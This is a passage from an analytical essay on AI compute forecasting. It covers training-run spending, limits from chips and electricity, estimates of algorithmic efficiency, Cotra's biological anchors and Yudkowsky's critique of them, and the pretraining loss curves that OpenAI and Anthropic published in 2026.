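News reports about AI spending usually give much larger numbers than $490 million because they count company budgets that pay for answering users, research and all training runs together. Anthropic spent almost $10 billion on compute and infrastructure between July and September 2026, according to Epoch AI, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. Its spending grows about fourfold a year and OpenAI's about threefold. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, testified that the company would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026.

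| What is counted | Cost | As a share of US GDP |
|---|---|---|
| Largest known training run (Grok 4, 2025) | $0.5 billion | 0.002% |
| Anthropic's compute, at the rate of Q3 2026 | $40 billion a year | 0.1% |
| OpenAI's compute, 2026 | $50 billion | 0.2% |
| Cotra's limit for one run | $300 billion | 1% |
| AI chips and data centres, all companies, 2026 | almost $1 trillion | 3% |

The last figure is from Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). The AI industry as a whole already invests several times the share of GDP that went into the Apollo program, though this investment is spread across many companies worldwide.

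Final training runs take up a small part even of research budgets. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimate that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research compute in 2024, about 10% of it on the final runs of released models. The rest went to experiments, synthetic training data and unreleased models. The final runs' share was 23% at MiniMax and 12% at Z.ai, two smaller Chinese companies. These estimates have wide error bars. Final runs probably account for a somewhat larger share of computing operations than of spending, because experiments tend to use chips less efficiently.

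Cotra's ceiling looks less realistic if final runs stay at 10% of research compute, because a company that spends $300 billion on one run would then need a research budget of $3 trillion, about a tenth of US GDP. If the 1% limit applies to the whole research budget instead, the largest run can cost only $30 billion. If costs grow 3.5-fold a year from Grok 4, they will reach that limit in late 2028. Developers could delay that by shifting compute from experiments to final runs.

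### Chips, time and electricity

Larger budgets only lead to larger training runs if there are enough chips to buy. The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from sixfold in 2023. To grow fivefold a year, training runs therefore have to double their share of the new capacity every year or last longer.

Training runs could use a much larger share of the available compute. Epoch AI estimates that AI chips equivalent to about 16 million H100s were in operation at the end of 2025. Together they could provide the 246 million H100-hours used to train Grok 4 in less than 16 hours, and OpenAI's share, equivalent to 1.7 million H100s, could provide them in six days. In a separate analysis of construction times, Epoch AI estimates that developers could sustain fivefold growth for another one to two years just by moving more of their compute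 to training.

OpenAI and Anthropic together had 15–20% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025, and to grow faster than the industry they would have to take capacity from everyone else. In Epoch AI's illustration, two companies with a combined 20% share quadruple their compute every year while the world's total triples. Their share doubles in two and a half years and reaches about 80% within five. After that, they can't grow faster than the industry. For the industry itself to grow fourfold a year, investment would have to more than double annually from a base of about $1 trillion. Supply is already tight enough that the price of renting a GPU rose by about 30% in early 2026.

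Longer runs are nearly used up as a source of growth. A developer with a fixed deadline can start early and train for longer, or wait and start with better chips and algorithms. Suppose the two together improve by a factor of e^g a year. A run of T years that ends at the deadline, and keeps the technology it started with, achieves a result proportional to

T × e^(−gT)

which is largest when T = 1/g. Epoch AI assumes that algorithms improve threefold a year and hardware 1.35-fold, so g = ln(3 × 1.35) = 1.4 and the best length is 0.71 years, or 8.6 months. On current trends, frontier runs will reach this length around May 2027, although the 90% interval stretches from August 2025 to September 2029. Once the length stops growing, fivefold growth falls to about 3.6-fold unless developers add chips faster.

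The size of single sites points to about the same date. The largest known data centre, Colossus 2 in Memphis, has the computing power of 1.5 million H100s. In nine months at a third of its peak speed, it could perform about 1.2 × 10²⁸ operations, 23 times as many as Grok 4 needed. If training compute grows fivefold a year from Grok 4, it will pass that level in mid-2027. Meta's Hyperion, with 3.7 million H100-equivalents, should be ready by January 2028, but by then the same trend will also pass what Hyperion could do in nine months.

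*Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders et al., 2025), which Heim co-wrote, covers 500 machines from 2019 to 2025. Performance doubled every nine months, while hardware cost and power use doubled every year. If this continues, the leading machine of 2030 will have two million chips, cost $200 billion and draw 9 gigawatts. Its peak speed would be 2 × 10²² operations per second, so nine months of training at a third of that speed would use 1.6 × 10²⁹ FLOP. If training compute grows fivefold a year from Grok 4, the largest run will need ten times as much by mid-2030. Developers could close part of the gap with lower-precision arithmetic or better utilisation, but they would probably also have to spread the run over several sites.

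Developers lack enough power in one place at one time, though total energy is not a problem. Grok 4's training took about 310 gigawatt-hours, which a one-gigawatt power station delivers in 13 days. Epoch AI estimates that a campus of 1 to 5 gigawatts would support runs of 10²⁸ to 3 × 10²⁹ FLOP. A network of data centres across the United States might have 2 to 45 gigawatts and support runs of 2 × 10³⁰ FLOP at most, if the connections between sites are fast enough. If training compute grows fivefold a year, it will reach even that upper limit in the autumn of 2030. Developers could go further by paying for new power stations, but these have to be planned three to five years ahead, so stations for a run in 2030 need to be on order by 2027.

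## Algorithmic efficiency and what compute can forecast

Limits on money, chips and electricity could slow the growth of training runs before 2030. Developers can still get more out of each operation by improving their algorithms, the third factor in Cotra's model. Heim left this factor out of part 2 of *Transformative AI and Compute* but called for more research on it because little was public.

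The best evidence in 2021 came from image recognition. In *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, Hernandez and Brown (2020) measured how much compute later networks needed to match AlexNet's 2012 score on ImageNet, a standard test. By 2019 the amount had fallen 44-fold, halving about every 16 months. For the higher score of ResNet-50, a later network, it halved every 17 months. They said it was unclear whether other tasks would show the same trend.

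The result also depends on the target score Hernandez and Brown chose. Early networks can reach an easy target just by using more compute, so better algorithms get little of the credit, but they get nearly all of it when the target is hard. In *Algorithmic progress in computer vision*, Erdil and Besiroglu (2022) calculated that this choice alone could change Hernandez and Brown's rate by a factor of about ten.

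Cotra assumed slower progress, with the compute needed halving every two to three years (an efficiency gain of 26–41% a year) until the total gain reaches a ceiling of one to five orders of magnitude.

### Estimates for language models

Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, analysed hundreds of models from 2012 to 2023 and separated the effects of compute and publication date. They found that the compute needed for a given performance fell 2.8-fold a year, or 22,000-fold over the whole period. But newer models also tend to be larger, which makes the two effects hard to separate. Whitfill argued in 2025 that correcting for this might cut the 22,000-fold total by about a factor of ten, which would mean that the compute needed roughly halved each year.

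Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, measured ability with test scores. Any one test is soon too easy to tell new models apart, so they put 179 models and 38 tests on a common scale with the formula

score = σ(α(C − D))

Here C is the model's capability, D is the test's difficulty, and α sets how quickly scores rise with capability. σ is an S-shaped curve from 0 to 100%, and a model scores 50% when C equals D. This step doesn't use compute data. Comparing the compute of models with similar capability then gives an efficiency gain of about sixfold a year. One likely reason for the higher figure is that test scores also reflect the later stages of training, which improved a lot after 2023.

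Some estimates of catch-up progress are much higher, from 16- to 60-fold a year. Catch-up progress is the fall in the compute that a later model needs to match an earlier frontier model. The main objection to these estimates is that later models have advantages unrelated to efficient training. Their developers may have tuned them to the tests, test questions may have leaked into their training data, and more of them have been trained in step-by-step reasoning. Some also learned from the outputs of a stronger model, whose own training compute the comparison leaves out. These objections are weaker against estimates based on pretraining alone. Even if the figures are right, they measure how fast the compute needed to catch up falls, and are little guide to how fast the frontier moves.

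| Estimate | What it measures | Gain per year |
|---|---|---|
| Cotra, assumption | Training a transformative model | 1.3–1.4× |
| Hernandez and Brown | Image recognition, 2012–2019 | 1.7× |
| Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues | Language models, 2012–2023 | 2.8× |
| Ho and colleagues | Scores on many tests | about 6× |
| Catch-up estimates | Matching an earlier frontier | 16–60× |

Cotra's rate of efficiency improvement looks too low, and her ceiling on the total gain may be too low as well. If efficiency has tripled each year since 2020, six years of progress multiply it by 729, almost three orders of magnitude. If it has grown sixfold each year, they multiply it by about 47,000, nearly all of the largest total gain she allowed. The comparison is loose because Cotra was estimating the compute needed for a transformative model, and gains on today's tests may not carry over to that.

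### Can the factors be multiplied?

Training compute grows about fivefold a year. If algorithmic efficiency improves sixfold a year, effective compute grows 30-fold a year and doubles every two and a half months. If efficiency improves threefold a year, effective compute grows 15-fold. Multiplying the two rates assumes that algorithms would have improved just as fast if training runs had stayed the same size.

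Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tested this in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* by training small language models with and without the main inventions of the past decade. Most of the inventions individually reduced the compute needed by less than half, and together they reduced it by less than a factor of ten. Adding published estimates for inventions they couldn't test brought the total to less than a factor of 100, far short of 22,000.

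Most of the missing gain, they argue, comes from inventions that help more as training runs grow. The largest is the switch from LSTMs, an older design that reads text one token at a time, to transformers. Suppose the avoidable part of a model's error falls as C^(−a) for the old design and C^(−b) for the new one, where C is compute and b is larger than a. The compute that the new design saves then grows in proportion to

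C^(1 − a/b)

With invented values of a = 0.08 and b = 0.10, the exponent is 0.2, and the saving quadruples each time compute grows a thousandfold. In the experiments, transformers needed 7.9 times less compute than LSTMs to reach an easy target and 29 times less to reach a harder one. Extending the trend to the larger training runs of 2023 gives a factor of 352.

A second gain of this kind came from a better rule for dividing compute between a larger model and more text. Developers in 2020 followed a rule that made models too large for their data. The 2022 correction, known as Chinchilla scaling, improved efficiency by a factor of 3.7 at 2023 scale. All other changes together contributed a factor of 2.6. The total gain is about 3,360-fold, or 2.1-fold a year, and the two scale-dependent changes account for 88% of it on a logarithmic scale.

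The mechanism is better established than these totals. The largest network in the experiments had 29 million parameters, and a small error in the exponents becomes a large error in the totals when extrapolated to runs of 10²² FLOP. But a separate experiment in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data* (Patel and Han, 2026) also found slow progress at small scale. Patel and Han trained small models with the public methods and datasets of each year from 2019 to 2025. Better data cut the compute needed by a factor of 12 and better models by a factor of 3.7. Together that is 44-fold in six years, or 1.9-fold a year. They suggest that the work on models mattered mainly because it made larger runs possible, by keeping training stable and fitting it into memory.

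Scale-dependence means that the efficiency factor in Cotra's model partly contains the compute factor, and that the choice of base year matters. Gundlach and colleagues give the example of a series of ever larger transformers that all use mixture-of-experts, a technique that activates only part of the network for each token. Their efficiency rises by about 63% a year when measured against LSTMs, but is always twice that of ordinary transformers. Effective compute in "2020 FLOPs" can therefore keep growing even when nobody has invented anything new.

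The size of this bias depends on how much the compared models differ in training compute. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, illustrates this with invented numbers. A company trains a model with 10²⁵ FLOP in 2025 and another with 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 2026. Matching the second model with 2025 methods would have taken 10²⁶ FLOP, so the apparent gain is 3.3-fold. At the old scale of 10²⁵ FLOP, the new methods might match what the old ones would have achieved with 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, a 2.5-fold gain. The bias is modest because compute only tripled between the two models, whereas it grew by several orders of magnitude over the decade that Gundlach and colleagues studied. Davidson guesses that companies measure their progress from one model to the next, and asks them to publish figures that would show whether they do.

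### When compute buys better algorithms

Compute also affects algorithms through research. Developers find better methods by running experiments, and experiments need chips. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker build this into a model in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*. A simplified version has algorithmic efficiency A improving at the rate

(dA/dt) / A = k · E^λ · A^(−φ)

where E is the compute available for research, λ is how much extra compute speeds research up, and φ is how quickly new ideas get harder to find. If A and E both grow at steady rates, the right-hand side has to stay constant, and that requires

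growth rate of A = (λ/φ) × growth rate of E

If research compute has grown fivefold a year and efficiency sixfold, then λ/φ is ln 6 / ln 5, or about 1.11. If compute growth now halves to 2.5-fold a year, efficiency growth eventually slows to 2.8-fold, and effective compute grows sevenfold a year. If efficiency growth didn't depend on compute growth, effective compute would still grow 15-fold a year (2.5 × 6).

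Whitfill, Snodin and Becker applied their model to the length of tasks that AI can complete, measured by how long the tasks take people. Under OpenAI's projections of its compute, AI would handle month-long tasks with 80% reliability seven years later than it would if the trend simply continued.

Their model rules out one way around a compute shortage, which is that AI itself does more of the research. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a formula that allows for this, with software progress proportional to

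(research labour)^0.55 × (research compute)^0.45

If AI multiplies labour by ten while compute stays fixed, progress becomes 3.5 times as fast. If compute also grows tenfold, progress becomes ten times as fast. METR, a group that evaluates AI models, attributed 80% of the recent acceleration in Anthropic's research to AI. Tadepalli argues that faster researchers also gave Anthropic a reason to buy more research compute, and that counting this separately brings AI's share below half. The exponents are assumptions, but whatever their values, the factors in Cotra's product influence one another.

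### The loss data of late 2026

In November 2026 OpenAI published the first public record of how its models improved in pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. The record gives the pretraining loss of 13 models, from GPT-3.5 onwards, on the same sample of OpenAI's own code. The loss is the average of −log p over all tokens in the sample, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next.

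Cotra and Denain (2026) found in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast. Loss normally falls more slowly as models improve, because each further reduction takes a larger multiple of compute.

The break may partly reflect a slow start. Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that OpenAI's loss barely moved in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, and that most of its progress came from later stages of training. In *gw's Shortform*, on the forum LessWrong, gw (2026) argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then released two years of accumulated research in one model around March 2026 and had spare compute for several quick increases in scale. If so, the steep part of the curve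 shows OpenAI catching up, and a forecaster shouldn't extrapolate from it.

Measurement error is another possibility. Mowshowitz reports that Toby Ord suspects it, and OpenAI acknowledges that its test sample is small. OpenAI also changed how it splits text into tokens when it moved from GPT-4 to GPT-4o in 2024, which could distort the flat part of the curve but not the break in 2026.

General measures of capability show no such break. Three METR researchers hypothesized on 5 December that models differ in how well they use additional output, which could keep the capability indices from showing an improvement in pretraining, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026).

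Anthropic published its own loss curve on 4 December. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026), the company's chief science officer, writes that algorithmic progress has dominated the recent growth in capabilities. Anthropic trained most of its 2026 Claude models with less than 10²⁶ operations, including some that advanced the frontier. *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026) cites a clarification from the company that this figure covers later training stages as well as pretraining. The statement covers only most of the models, so the largest may have used more.

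Some of the models that advanced the frontier in 2026 needed less than a fifth of the compute that Grok 4 had used a year earlier, which is strong evidence against inferring capability from training compute alone. The drop also fits the higher estimates of algorithmic progress better than the lower ones. If compute grows fivefold a year and efficiency threefold, compute contributes more to progress. If efficiency grows sixfold, the two contribute almost equally. Algorithms clearly dominate only if efficiency grows even faster or if a company's training runs grow more slowly than the general trend, as Anthropic's may have. Kaplan still calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research.

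### Biological anchors and their critics

Compute is measurable, and its growth can be partly forecast because chip factories and power stations take years to build. In *A compute-based framework for thinking about the future of AI* (2023), published by Epoch AI, Barnett argues that growing compute has also driven much of the progress in algorithms.

To turn a compute forecast into a date for an AI capability, a forecaster has to know how much compute that capability requires. Barnett and Besiroglu tried to calculate this without comparisons to biology in *The Direct Approach* (2023). The amount of text an ideal judge needs to tell a language model's writing from a person's is inversely proportional to the gap between the model's loss and the lowest possible loss. That gap shrinks as a power of compute. If the judge still can't tell the difference after reading a text as long as a scientific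 paper, the model can presumably do the work of writing one.

The answer is very sensitive to that exponent. Gundlach and colleagues cite a value of 0.154 from the original Chinchilla study, but measured 0.093 themselves with different data. Doubling the length of convincing text takes 90 times as much compute with the first exponent (2^(1/0.154)) and about 1,700 times as much with the second. If effective compute grows 30-fold a year, each doubling takes 1.3 years with the first exponent and 2.2 years with the second.

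Cotra's anchors are further apart. A brain performs about 10²⁴ FLOP by age 32 (10¹⁵ operations a second for a billion seconds), while her estimate for all of evolution is about 10⁴¹. Grok 4 used 500 times the lifetime figure without transforming the economy, so that figure by itself was too low as a requirement. The anchors are 17 orders of magnitude apart, but effective compute would cover that distance in under 12 years if it grew 30-fold a year, or in 24 years if it grew fivefold.

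Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the field of AI alignment, rejected the whole approach in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021). He argued that brains and computer programs use computation so differently that we can infer almost nothing about how much one needs from how much the other needs. He compared the approach to predicting AI from the brain's energy consumption, which is measurable but also irrelevant. In his view, the compute requirement depends on the algorithm, which nobody knew, and a smooth efficiency curve couldn't fix this because the next important idea might cut the requirement by any amount. He also pointed to Hans Moravec, who in 1988 used a similar comparison with the brain to predict human-level machines by about 2010.

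In *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors* (2021), Holden Karnofsky, then co-head of Open Philanthropy, agreed that the anchors can't pinpoint a date but valued them as a rough bound. He reasoned that methods like today's would probably suffice once developers could afford enormous amounts of compute, and that a better idea could only bring the date forward, so the framework's forecast is more likely to be too late than too early.

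Cotra's forecasts have moved in the direction Karnofsky expected. In 2020 her median date for transformative AI was about 2050. In her *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines* (2022) it was 2040, partly because she had come to think that AI able to speed up research would be enough, and that such AI would need less training than she had assumed. In a published discussion in 2023 she gave a median of 13 years, or 2036, for AI able to do nearly all remote jobs. The three dates aren't directly comparable because the definitions differ. Most of the 2022 revision came from a change in her view of what AI would have to do, which better hardware forecasts couldn't have told her.

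Yudkowsky's objection is the stronger argument when people use the anchors to forecast a single date. Karnofsky's defence holds if they use the anchors as he proposed, to argue that transformative AI is unlikely to arrive much later than some date, but it does little to show how soon it could arrive.

### What training compute misses

The clearest gap concerns reinforcement learning, a later stage of training in which a model attempts tasks and learns from the attempts that succeed. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-4o and its reasoning model o3 had about the same pretraining loss but scored 127 and 149 on Epoch AI's capability index. On the original scale of Ho and colleagues, the difference is 0.74 units. The frontier was advancing by 0.55 units a year on that scale, so the step from GPT-4o to o3 equaled about 16 months of frontier progress,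 and much of that gain came from reinforcement learning.

A count of all training operations includes this stage but doesn't show how much more some operations achieve than others. Ho and Berg estimated in 2025 that the change to reasoning models was worth as much as ten times the pretraining compute. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found a one-off jump with reasoning models, followed by progress two to three times as fast as for other models. Nobody could have predicted from a compute curve when OpenAI's and Anthropic's progress would speed up. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a running thread on LessWrong, nostalgebraist observes that OpenAI's rate of progress roughly doubled in 2024 and Anthropic's only in late 2025, and suggests that both changes may have had the same cause.

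Distillation, or training a model on a stronger model's outputs, creates an error in the other direction, because the compute used to train the stronger model is counted toward that model, which may belong to another company. A compute threshold based on what the first developer needed may therefore be far too high for the next.

Compute at the time of use also matters, since the same reasoning model can do better or worse depending on how much compute its user allots to each answer. Developers also use extra training compute to reduce the compute needed to run a model. Patel and Han report that frontier models train on up to 100 times as much text as would be best for their size if only training compute mattered, because smaller models take less compute to run. Two models with equal training compute can therefore differ a lot in ability.

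A forecaster could track a company's total compute, including what it uses for experiments, reinforcement learning and answering users. This would fit Kaplan's view of compute as a research resource, most of which goes to work other than final training runs. But the anchors and the Direct Approach both estimate the compute needed for a single training run, and nobody has a comparable estimate of the research compute needed to invent transformative AI.
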